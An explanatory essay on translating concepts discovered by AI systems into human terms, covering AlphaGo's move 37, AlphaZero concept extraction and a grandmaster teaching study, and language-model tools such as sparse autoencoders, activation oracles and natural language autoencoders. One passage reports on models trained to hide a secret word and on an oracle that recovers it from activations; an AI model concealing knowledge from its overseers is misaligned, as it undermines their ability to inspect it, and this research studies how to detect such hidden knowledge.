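# Using AI Systems to Translate Machine-Found Concepts into Forms People Can Grasp: Prospects and Limits

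## What machine-found concepts are and what a translation must do

Some AI systems find things that people do not know, such as a plan in chess, a proof or a regularity in scientific data. They store these findings as numbers, search trees or long programs, which nobody can simply read. Researchers have therefore proposed that AI systems should translate what they find into words, examples, pictures, simulations or formulas that people can use. This proposal belongs to interpretability, the field that studies how AI systems work inside, but the goal of the proposal is as much to learn from the systems as to inspect them. A move in the board game Go is the standard example of a finding that needs translating.

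In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 world titles. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone) on the fifth line from the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of what followed. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalls that Go players learn from an early age to play the shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line, and that some of them suspected the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who helped make AlphaGo, was watching with colleagues in London. Many in the room could not explain the move and spent the next hour or two guessing at the plan behind it. About a hundred moves later, according to *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), the stone was exactly where AlphaGo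 needed it to win.

In one sense, DeepMind could explain the move at once. AlphaGo combined a search through possible continuations with two neural networks, which Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page describes as a policy network that selects moves and a value network that predicts the winner. Michael Redmond, the professional who gave the English commentary, told the American Go E-Journal the next day that a programmer had checked the files and found a probability of about one in ten thousand for the move. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, explains in material for a Barbican Centre exhibition that this was AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a player would choose the move. The search then ranked the move first despite this low estimate. This explains how the program chose the move, but it doesn't tell a player when to play a shoulder hit on the fifth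 line.

People later did some of the translating by hand. In *Innovations of AlphaGo*, Baker and Fan (2017) described several of the program's habits in words and diagrams. One is an early invasion of the corner, which textbooks had long rejected because it gives the opponent too much "influence", the effect of stones on the area around them. AlphaGo leaves out a few of the usual exchanges, so it takes the territory while giving up only moderate influence. At least one professional had already tried this in an official game. Baker and Fan worked from games rather than the network's internal numbers, so they did not establish whether anything inside AlphaGo corresponds to "influence".

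### Activations and directions

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that is recognisable across different contexts. It need not have a natural human description. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter definition, in which a concept is a "unit of knowledge" that helps to solve a task and contains nothing superfluous. Schut and colleagues test for both properties by checking whether another agent can learn the concept and use it. The stricter definition suits translation better because it excludes patterns that recur inside a network but don't help to solve a task.

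A neural network processes an input in layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers called the activation, often thousands of them, with one number for each "neuron". Early researchers found some neurons that seemed to stand for a single concept, but many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to people. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts must share neurons.

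Hence the move from single neurons to directions. Think of an activation with *d* numbers as a point in a space of *d* dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis, in its simplest form, treats the activation *h* as a weighted sum,

*h* = *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*a*ₘ,

where each *a* is a fixed direction that stands for one concept and each *z* is the strength of that concept in the present input. The classic illustration, which Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, retell, comes from word representations. Subtract the numbers for "queen" from those for "king", and the result is close to "man" minus "woman". A single direction seems to carry gender. The illustration flatters the method somewhat: one well-known set of word representations solved 75% of such analogies on an earlier test and under 30% on a larger one.

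To find the direction for a concept such as "striped", researchers collect pictures with stripes and pictures without, run both through the network, and fit a flat boundary between the two groups of activations. The direction perpendicular to the boundary is the concept vector. They can then measure how far a new activation lies along it, or shift an activation along it and see whether the network becomes more likely to answer "zebra".

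The choice of concept matters a great deal when reading a model's activations. Lee and colleagues report an experiment on a small language model that had learned the board game Othello from records of games. Linear probes, which are simple readouts of activations, did poorly at telling black stones from white ones (62–75% accuracy). When the researchers used probes to tell "my stone" from "your stone" instead, accuracy rose to 99%. The activations had encoded the board all along, but in terms the researchers had not tried first. Someone looking for a concept that people do not have is in a worse position, because they have no ready-made second description to try.

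A single direction is a straight line, so it also misses part of the structure of some concepts. Language models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles, for example, and some arrange numbers along a spiral. *MAxBench* (2026) therefore also uses flat subspaces of several dimensions and curved surfaces. It proposes that a good representation of a concept should be complete (everything relevant to the concept is recoverable from it) and exclusive (nothing else is). Even a direction that successfully changes a model's behaviour may be incomplete. Researchers can steer a language model towards or away from refusing requests with one direction, but Barez and colleagues point out that other structures for refusal may exist elsewhere in the model. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility, because a linear probe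 may be unable to recover each concept from an activation even when that activation is a sum of concept directions.

Schut and colleagues call linearity a strong assumption with a surprising amount of evidence behind it, and accept that they may miss concepts that are not linear. That limitation seems acceptable for a first search. But a translator working from a concept vector may receive only part of the concept, and explaining that part well will not recover the rest.

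### What people and machines represent

The field's usual picture of the problem comes from Been Kim, an interpretability researcher. It has two overlapping circles, H for what humans represent and M for what machines represent. M ∩ H is what both represent, H − M is what only humans represent, and M − H is what only machines represent. In a 2022 talk, summarised in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), Kim put move 37 in M − H and described the goal as enlarging the overlap. Schut and colleagues complain that most interpretability research tries to fit M into M ∩ H by looking inside machines for concepts that people already have. Four years after Kim's talk, Barez and colleagues still describe the study of concepts without a human counterpart as underexplored.

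The picture needs some care. H changes over time and differs between people. Silver says that the idea behind move 37 is now part of Go knowledge, so it has presumably crossed into the overlap, at least for strong players. And superhuman play does not prove that M − H contains anything. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of it: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. Only the last two give a translator something to work with. Redmond's account of move 37 leaves room for the first, because the policy network rated the move as very unlikely and the search promoted it. If the reason for a move lies in thousands of variations with nothing much in common, a short and true account of it may not exist. (Schut and colleagues went on to look for M − H in AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself chess, and to teach what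 they found to grandmasters.)

Translation involves a source system that has the finding, a translator that puts it into another form, and a reader who has to use it. For the corner invasion, AlphaGo was the source system, Baker and Fan were the translators, and Go players were the readers. In the present proposal, the translator is an AI system. It may even be a copy of the source system, as in natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text and back.

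The best form for a translation depends on the finding and the reader. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, notes that text is easy to follow but consists of discrete tokens, so it may express less than a format with continuous values. An engineer may want a list of influential neurons, while a chess player will get more from a few well-chosen positions. A picture suits a spatial pattern, a simulation lets the reader vary the conditions, and a formula is compact and easy to test on new data. Schut places translation last of four steps. The first three are to decide what the explanation is for and therefore what it must achieve, search for the knowledge inside the model, and check that this knowledge influences the model's behaviour. The check comes before translation because a large network can encode many things by chance and never use them.

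### Plausible, predictive and still wrong

Suppose a small network controls the vents of a greenhouse. It receives readings of air temperature and brightness, but it multiplies the temperature reading by zero and opens the vents when the brightness passes a threshold. A translator mistakenly says that the network opens the vents when the air is warmer than 25 degrees. The gardener finds this rule sensible and checks it against the log of the past 200 days. The rule agrees with the network on 196 of them, because bright days in this greenhouse are nearly always warm.

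The explanation is plausible because it convinces its reader. It also has behavioural fidelity, because the reader can use it to predict what the network does, at least on days like those in the log. But it is not faithful, because it misdescribes the computation that produces the behaviour. On a bright, freezing January morning, the gardener will expect the vents to stay closed, but the network will open them and the seedlings will die.

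Conversely, Schut observes that a faithful statement can have low fidelity. For example, "the network reads the brightness sensor" is true but by itself predicts very little. A complete description of every multiplication would be faithful and predict everything the network does, but most readers would get nothing from it.

According to Schut, how faithful a translation must be to the machine's internals depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a system is safe needs to know what it really computes, but someone who wants to learn about the world can accept a less faithful explanation, provided it captures the true causes in the domain. If the gardener wants to know when plants need air, the temperature rule may well be better than anything in the network. This seems right, but it helps only readers who can check the explanation against the world independently, as a Go player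 can by trying out an idea over many games. Other readers have no reason to trust the translation except that it is supposed to describe what the system found, so for them faithfulness still matters.

### Two tests

Researchers measure plausibility by asking readers and behavioural fidelity by comparing predictions with outputs. Faithfulness is harder to measure, and they rely mainly on two tests.

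The reconstruction test runs the translation backwards. For an activation *h*, a second system receives only the translation and produces its best guess at the original, *ĥ*. A common score is

1 − (average squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*) / (average squared distance between *h* and the mean activation).

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the guesses are no better than always answering with the mean. For a game strategy, the equivalent test is to give the description to another player and see whether they make the same moves. The test catches translations that are vague or omit information. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that it shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, which a false description can also do. In the greenhouse, a reconstructor might be able to use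 "a hot day, 31 degrees" to recover an activation that encodes only brightness, because it has learned that heat and brightness go together.

In the intervention test, researchers change a network's internal state in the way the translation implies and check whether the network then behaves as the translation predicts. Suppose that on a cool, dull day they overwrite the temperature value inside the greenhouse network with 30 degrees and leave the brightness value unchanged. According to the gardener's rule, the vents should open, but they stay shut, so the rule fails the test.

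Šekrst and Geld take their example of a good intervention test from work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) on Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A person would probably go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, but a model could have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin. The researchers traced which internal features contributed to which, and found that a "Texas" feature became active before the model produced "Austin". To test the hypothesis that the model had gone through Texas, they suppressed this feature and put a "California" feature in its place. The model then answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had been only a by-product of reading "Dallas", the swap should not have changed the answer.

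This is strong evidence, but Šekrst and Geld point out a limit. The features came from a substitute model, which the researchers had trained to imitate Claude and had built so that its parts were visible. If the substitute computes the same outputs in a different way, the labels do not describe how Claude works. But the answer "Sacramento" came from Claude itself, and a badly mistaken substitute would tend to predict effects that do not appear. Each tracing also took a good deal of human work on a single prompt. And a successful swap does not show that the researchers have found the whole mechanism. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can identify one real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

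The Dallas case is also easy because everyone involved already has the concepts of Texas and California, and anyone with an atlas can say what the answer should be after the swap. With a machine-unique concept, the prediction has to come from the translation itself. To test a proposed account of the idea behind move 37, an experimenter would first have to use it to predict which moves AlphaGo should prefer when the corresponding state is strengthened, weakened or removed. If the account is too vague to yield a prediction, the test cannot show that it is wrong, however convincing it sounds to a Go player.

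## The case that machine concepts can be extracted and taught to people

If nobody can put a machine-unique concept into words precise enough to test, one option is to teach it by example. Chess coaches seldom define a theme they want to teach. They set a few positions in which the theme decides the game, let the pupil get some of them wrong, and then show the right moves. Schut and colleagues tried this with four grandmasters, using concepts drawn from AlphaZero. They described the work in a 2023 preprint and published a revised version in PNAS, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev et al., 2025). The case for teaching by example relies heavily on this work because it covers every step from finding concepts in the network's activations to teaching them to people.

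### Human concepts came first

AlphaZero never saw a human game, so its activations might have had nothing to do with how people think about chess. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in those activations. They computed the values of more than a hundred concepts for positions from 100,000 recorded human games. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player is in check or still has both bishops, and others came from the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. They then fitted linear probes for these concepts to AlphaZero's activations, layer by layer and at many points during training.

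The probes could read many of the concepts, at least in part. They typically did badly for roughly the first 32,000 of a million training steps. After that, accuracy rose steeply with depth and levelled off by about the tenth layer. The same probes did badly on the raw board and on an untrained network, so training must have made the concepts easier to read. McGrath and colleagues point out that their method shows only correlation, so a concept the probes can read may not influence any move.

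Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from AlphaZero's activations as training went on, then harder again as AlphaZero grew stronger. The probe for Stockfish's overall score also had some large errors. In 12 of the positions where it was most wrong, it rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. The activations seem to have reflected the coming capture already, while Stockfish's formula did not. A poor match with a human concept can therefore mean that the machine has a better version of it.

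Since the readable concepts had mostly appeared by the tenth layer, McGrath and colleagues suggested that the later layers either choose the move or compute something outside their list of concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report a consistent result from a different kind of network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They studied a transformer (the type of network behind language models) that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65% in the deeper layers. They describe the deeper representations as "alien". That may be right, but accuracy could also fall because a general notion like control of the centre is no longer needed once the network has nearly computed its move. The drop is a reason to search the late layers for new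 concepts, but it doesn't show that they contain any.

### Turning a preference into a vector

Schut and colleagues had no named concepts to start from, so they used AlphaZero's own choices. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through continuations and records how promising each one looks and how often the search has visited it. The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with inferior lines that the search had considered. They argued that if there was a reason for the choice, some concept should be more strongly present along the chosen line. They ignored pairs of lines with similar records, because the choice between those may have been arbitrary.

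Suppose an activation had only two numbers. After one move, it is (3, 5) in the chosen line and (3, 2) in an inferior line. After the next move, it is (1, 4) in the chosen line and (6, 1) in the inferior one. The vector (0, 1) gives the chosen line the higher score both times, 5 to 2 and then 4 to 1. The vector (1, 1) fails at the second move, where it gives the inferior line the higher score, 7 to 5. So (0, 1) is a candidate for whatever AlphaZero was pursuing. It is also the simpler vector, since it uses only one of the numbers.

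The full problem has the same form:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*, *j*) for all *t* ≤ *T* and *j* ≤ *J*.

Here *z*⁺(*t*) is the activation *t* moves into the chosen line, and *z*⁻(*t*, *j*) is the activation *t* moves into an inferior line that branches off at move *j*. *T* is the length of the lines, and *J* is the latest branching point. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries of *v*. Making this sum small forces most entries to zero, which is how Schut and colleagues put into practice their demand that a concept contain nothing superfluous. For plans that prevent something, the inequality runs the other way. (In this bare form a vector of zeros would satisfy every condition, so a working version also has to require some positive margin.)

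One position supplies relatively few inequalities, and a vector in one of the relevant layers has 16,384 entries, so many different vectors will satisfy the conditions. Some will fit only that position, and others will represent ideas that every club player knows. Comparing the chosen line with several inferior ones narrows the choice, but the filters applied afterwards remove most of the unsuitable vectors.

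The researchers first tried the method on concepts that already had names. For strategic themes from a standard collection of puzzles, the vectors gave the right ordering in 90 to 92% of the tests on unseen positions, compared with 73 to 77% for concepts from Stockfish. Schut's thesis also describes an intervention test in which the researchers shifted AlphaZero's activations along the vector for a theme. AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on that theme, most clearly with the vectors that had also done well on unseen positions. This is good evidence that the method can find directions that AlphaZero uses. But the puzzle collection included a list of correct moves for each theme, and no such list exists for a new concept.

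### Two filters

To find new concepts, the researchers had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself from a wide range of openings. They compared two late versions of the program, 75 points apart on chess's Elo rating scale and both stronger than any human player. They kept the positions where the two versions chose different moves and the difference mattered by the stronger version's evaluation. This left 3,974 positions in which to look for concepts that AlphaZero had learned only at the end of its training.

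They also had to decide which layers to search. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network, then counted the independent directions that each set of activations spanned. In layer 19, the last before the network divides into a part that picks moves and a part that predicts the result, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' games 7,857. In layer 23, which belongs to the move-picking part, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw board positions showed no such gap (728 against 730), so more varied positions alone do not explain it.

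The first filter tests whether a concept is teachable. For each vector, the researchers searched AlphaZero's games for other positions, which they call prototypes, where the same vector scored the chosen line above an inferior one. In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead pulls the queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, and only this slow plan keeps White's advantage.

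The student at this stage was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers trained copies of it on some of the prototypes and tested them on the rest. For comparison, they trained other copies on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The copies trained on prototypes learned much faster. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 further rounds of ordinary training.

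Schut and colleagues report that requiring the pupil to start below 20% agreement removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. That figure is therefore not the share of concepts that the pupil tried and failed to learn.

The second filter is for novelty. The researchers took the *k* main directions *h*₁, …, *h*ₖ in the activations from human games, and the corresponding directions *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ from AlphaZero's games. They then compared how well each set could rebuild the vector:

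novelty = min ‖*v* − Σ*βᵢhᵢ*‖² − min ‖*v* − Σ*γᵢaᵢ*‖²,

where *β* and *γ* are whatever weights give the best fit. A positive score means that AlphaZero's directions do the better job. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed another 27.1% of those remaining. Out of every thousand candidates, about 17 survive both filters.

The novelty score measures what happens in games, which can differ from what players know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get to use it because opponents avoid it. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which probably gives them an advantage on this test. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty in chess is partly subjective, since almost any new idea will resemble a known one, such as sacrificing a piece for long-term pressure. They chose a numerical criterion to avoid that argument.

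### Four grandmasters

The four human pupils were near the top level of human chess. Three had ratings between 2700 and 2800, and the fourth was not far below 2700. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The published scores do not identify individual players.

In phase 1, each player tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In phase 2, the players saw the same puzzles again, along with AlphaZero's move and its main lines of calculation. They got no commentary, although programs that put an engine's moves into words already existed. In phase 3, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Puzzles were randomly assigned to phase 1 or phase 3, and the players were never told what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it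 matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct in phase 1 | Correct in phase 3 | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |

(The preprint gives the fourth player 44% in phase 3, which is seven out of 16. The PNAS version counts 15 puzzles but still prints the old gain of 6 percentage points.)

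All four players improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. If every puzzle were equally hard and nobody had learned anything, luck would produce a difference this large only a few times in a hundred. That is an impressive gain from a dozen or so worked examples for people who have played chess all their lives and used engines for much of their careers.

But the result depends heavily on grandmaster 1. The other players together gained six puzzles out of about 40, which could easily be luck. The player with the lowest first score gained the most, and the player with the highest gained the least. Teaching might produce that pattern, but so would chance, since anyone who scores zero partly through bad luck will tend to do better next time. The puzzles in phase 3 were also new, so scores could have risen because that batch was slightly easier. Splitting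 the puzzles at random does not rule this out with only 12 in a batch.

Each of the 13 concepts was taught to a single player. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, so there was no sign of learning on five. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. The gains add up to 11 puzzles, and even if they were spread as evenly as eight rises, three ties and two falls allow, the standard error would be about 0.32. The average gain would then be fewer than three standard errors above zero, which is still evidence of improvement but much weaker.

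The more serious gap is that nobody tested the players on concepts they had not studied. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's answers, a strong player may simply become more suspicious of the natural move. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but reply that players at this level look for non-obvious moves all the time, so they should be hard to prime in this way. That is reasonable up to a point, especially for Kramnik, who had already studied AlphaZero's play as a co-author with McGrath and colleagues. But if small nudges have little effect on such players, the lesson itself should have little effect too. In the thesis, Schut adds that a general improvement would also be welcome, given how well engines play. It would be welcome, but it would not show that a player had learned a particular concept from AlphaZero.

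The experiment with the earlier version of AlphaZero included such a comparison. Copies that studied prototypes of one concept improved more on random positions than copies that had studied random positions. So the prototypes were good chess lessons in general, apart from the concept they were meant to teach. If they work the same way on people, the grandmasters would have scored higher even without learning any of the 13 concepts.

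### One pawn, one square

One of the phase 1 puzzles shows the difficulty the players faced. Chess players name each square by a letter for its column and a number for its row, with White starting on rows 1 and 2. On White's ninth move, the grandmaster puts a bishop on e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero puts it on g5 instead, where Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then drops back to e3, the square the grandmaster chose. Each side has made one extra move, and the only difference is that the black pawn is one square further forward.

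That pawn is part of the shelter that Black's king is about to move into. In one of the lines that AlphaZero calculated, the two sides exchange knights, and White's queen captures a pawn in the centre. A black knight then moves and uncovers an attack on the queen. White takes the knight anyway and gives up the queen for a bishop. By the usual count, White has given up nine points for six. Yet White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

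In AlphaZero's main line, Black plays differently, so the sacrifice never happens and White ends up with a slight advantage. The possibility of the sacrifice still matters because it takes a good option away from Black. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and gave more reasons for it, including that the pawn on h6 gives White's advancing pawns something to attack.

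How quickly the grandmaster understood the move can count for or against the case. Schut and colleagues say that provoking a weakness is a familiar idea and that the novelty is in the queen sacrifice, which White makes for long-term pressure rather than immediate gain. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* examines the same line and argues instead that people often know an idea and even notice it in a position, but reject the move because they miss something later in the line. On this view, the grandmasters lacked calculating power, which no set of examples can supply.

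An observation in Schut's thesis lends this some support. In phase 3, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another, which counted as a wrong answer. They apparently saw the idea but didn't trust it. Schut suspects that they fell back on familiar strategies despite having learned the new concept. If so, the scores understate what they learned. But the comments are also consistent with the players having recognised the idea all along and misjudged where it led.

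Schut and colleagues conjecture that people and AlphaZero have many of the same ideas but differ in when they treat an idea as worth considering. Human players learn early to count material and protect the king, and they stop looking at moves that break those rules. AlphaZero has no such habits. Knowing when an idea applies would be a kind of knowledge, and examples are a sensible way to teach it because it is hard to state as a rule. It is also less exotic than a concept that people have never had.

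### What the players took away

The player who missed the bishop move solved none of the four puzzles on that concept in phase 1 and two out of four in phase 3. The thesis includes four of these eight positions, with enough analysis to look for what they have in common.

In the first, the bishop provokes a pawn into a worse position. In the second, White makes a quiet queen move that keeps a black knight out of an important square, and later pushes a pawn in front of White's own king, a plan that the grandmaster called "not natural". The player missed both but found two others. In one, a bishop move ties a black rook to the defence of a pawn before White starts play on the other side of the board. In the other, Black makes a bishop move that discourages White from advancing a pawn.

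A human reader will probably see two ideas here, forcing a concession and preventing the opponent's plan, and strong players know both. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of one's pieces. That description would fit many good chess moves. They acknowledge that it is "perhaps not immediately clear" what the examples have in common from AlphaZero's point of view.

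Schut and colleagues tried to explain the new concept vectors by linking them to named ones. A line on a graph joins two concepts if they tend to be strong in the same positions. Schut compares this to explaining the Dutch word *gezellig*, which has no English equivalent, through words such as "cosiness" and "warmth". The concept behind the bishop move was linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces. But the graph contains more than 180,000 links, 29% of all those possible, and a concept with so many links is hard to pin down by listing a few. In a small check, a network trained on one concept did better on that concept's neighbours in the graph than on other concepts, so the links carry some information.

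The players saw only positions and moves, not the vector, and each formed some idea, or perhaps none, of what the moves had in common. At least three things could have produced the better scores. A player may have learned the regularity that the vector encodes, or a different one, such as "look for a move that provokes a weakness", that happens to give the same answer on some of the puzzles. Or the player may have learned only to give strange moves a second look. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants to win more games. Go players changed their style after AlphaGo without anyone extracting a vector for them. But extraction is the part of the method that takes the most effort, and only the first outcome would show that a person had learned AlphaZero's concept intact.

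Telling these explanations apart would not require a very large study. Each player could study half of the concepts and take a test on all of them. If scores rose only on the half they had studied, that would be evidence against the third explanation. The test could also include positions in which AlphaZero prefers the natural move, to identify players who have only learned to favor surprising moves. Schut and colleagues have published all the puzzles they used, so other researchers could run much of this study with new players, even though AlphaZero's code and games remain proprietary.

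Separating the first explanation from the second is harder. The experimenter would have to ask players what idea they had formed, then find positions in which that idea and the vector favour different moves. This requires access to the network's activations. Outsiders don't have access to AlphaZero's, but researchers could repeat the whole procedure with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design.

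## The case that language models can put internal states into words

The grandmasters had to work out for themselves what each set of positions had in common, because nobody could put AlphaZero's concept vectors into words. When the source system is a language model, researchers can try to train a copy of it to describe the activations directly, because the copy already processes the same kind of activations and writes English.

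### Labels for neurons and features

The first large attempt, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 read passages of text along with a neuron's response to each word, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. It then used only that description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of a passage. Each description's score measured how well these predictions matched the real responses. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes one neuron's label as "movies, characters, and entertainment".

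According to OpenAI's announcement, over 1,000 of the 307,200 labels (about one in 300) scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and people still wrote better labels than GPT-4. The score also measures only behavioural fidelity. A neuron that responds to full stops might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences, and the label "responds to full stops" would score the same in both cases. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the labels more strictly, by checking whether each neuron responded to all and only the text its label described and whether the concept affected the output through that neuron. It found high error rates and little or no causal effect, even for the labels in which GPT-4 was most confident.

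Part of the trouble was the choice of unit. Because of superposition, a single neuron will often have no short description. Sparse autoencoders look for better units. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through an intermediate code. In the version that *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes, an encoder turns an activation *h* into a longer list of numbers *c*. A decoder then uses those numbers as weights to build a copy, *ĥ*, from a learned dictionary of directions, as in the linear representation hypothesis. Training minimises

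‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *α*(|*c*₁| + |*c*₂| + … + |*c*ₘ|).

The first term rewards accurate copies. The second pushes most of the *c* values to zero, so each activation uses only a few directions. *α* sets the balance between the two terms. The directions are called features, and training finds them without anyone naming a concept first.

A sparse autoencoder could in principle pick out a machine-unique concept, but it would output the concept as a direction, or feature, that still needs a name. Šekrst and Geld point out that nothing in the training rewards directions that people can interpret. To name a feature after training, a person or a model looks at the passages where it is strongest and writes down what they share. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended the use of models for this naming from neurons to millions of features. The names may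 still describe something that merely tends to accompany the feature.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to label features without example passages. They inserted a feature's direction into a language model's activations and trained the later layers to write the label. The model could then label features outside its training set, including features from separately trained dictionaries.

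### Answering questions about activations

A verbaliser is a language model that takes activations as input and describes them in text. The simplest way to get one is to take a copy of the model that produced an activation, insert the activation where a word's representation would normally go, and ask the copy what the activation means. This works badly without training. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) explain in *LatentQA* that activations from the middle of a network look quite different from the vectors its first layer normally receives, so the copy has to learn to interpret them.

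Training a verbaliser takes examples of activations with correct descriptions, and no list of these exists. Pan and colleagues made their own by giving the source system a known instruction, such as "Imagine you are a pirate", followed by an ordinary question about the colour of the sky. Another language model, which was shown the instruction, wrote questions and answers about it, such as how the assistant would speak (like a pirate). The verbaliser then learned to produce those answers from the activations. In some examples, it received activations only from the question about the sky, because otherwise it could have learned just to find the word "pirate" in the activations for the instruction.

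In one test, Pan and colleagues told a model to play one of 25 scientists, none of whom had appeared in the verbaliser's training. The verbaliser received activations from the user's side of the conversation, while GPT-4 received the text of both sides. The verbaliser's answers led to the right scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4's did. In one conversation, the model played Claude Shannon and hinted at codebreaking. GPT-4 could not tell whether the scientist was Shannon or Alan Turing, but the verbaliser's answers, based on the activations, pointed to Shannon.

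Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on a broader mixture of about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive, and a task of predicting the words before or after the ones that produced the activations. Any text can supply examples for that task. They tested the resulting models, which they call activation oracles, on models trained to keep something secret. One set of 20 models had learned to play the party game Taboo, giving hints towards a secret word such as "moon" without using it. Given activations from prompts that did not contain the word, an oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. The oracle had not been trained on activations from any model with such extra training.

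Twenty-one per cent is low in absolute terms, but the word was nowhere in the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a common confound, in which a verbaliser may recover the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. Its answer would then reflect the prompt rather than how the source system processed it. Secrets that exist only in the model's weights are harder to recover this way.

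All these verbalisers learn from known answers. These can come from an instruction, a film review or the next few words of a web page, but no trainer can write the correct answer for a machine-unique concept. The user also has to think of the question. An oracle can say whether a text is positive if someone asks, but people are unlikely to ask about a concept they lack.

### The natural language autoencoder

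In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that needs no correct descriptions for its main stage of training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the numerical code of an autoencoder with English text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts. The verbaliser *V* turns an activation *h* into a description *z*, and the reconstructor *R* turns the description back into an activation, *ĥ* = *R*(*z*). Training tries to make the average of

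‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

as small as possible over activations from a large body of text.

Both parts start as copies of the source system. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one token (a word or piece of a word). It replies with four or five short snippets. The reconstructor reads only these snippets. It consists of the source system's layers up to the one that produced the activation, about two-thirds of the way through in the main Claude models. A final step multiplies its last activation by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector to produce *ĥ*.

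Untrained copies produce nonsense when they receive an activation as if it were a word, so the researchers gave them a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to name the four or five features most useful to a language model in predicting what comes next. For a passage on Korean history that broke off after "Annals of the Jos", the summary mentioned the formal style of a chronicle and the need to complete the word "Joseon". The verbaliser learned to produce such summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. Opus 4.5 was given only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the activations contain.

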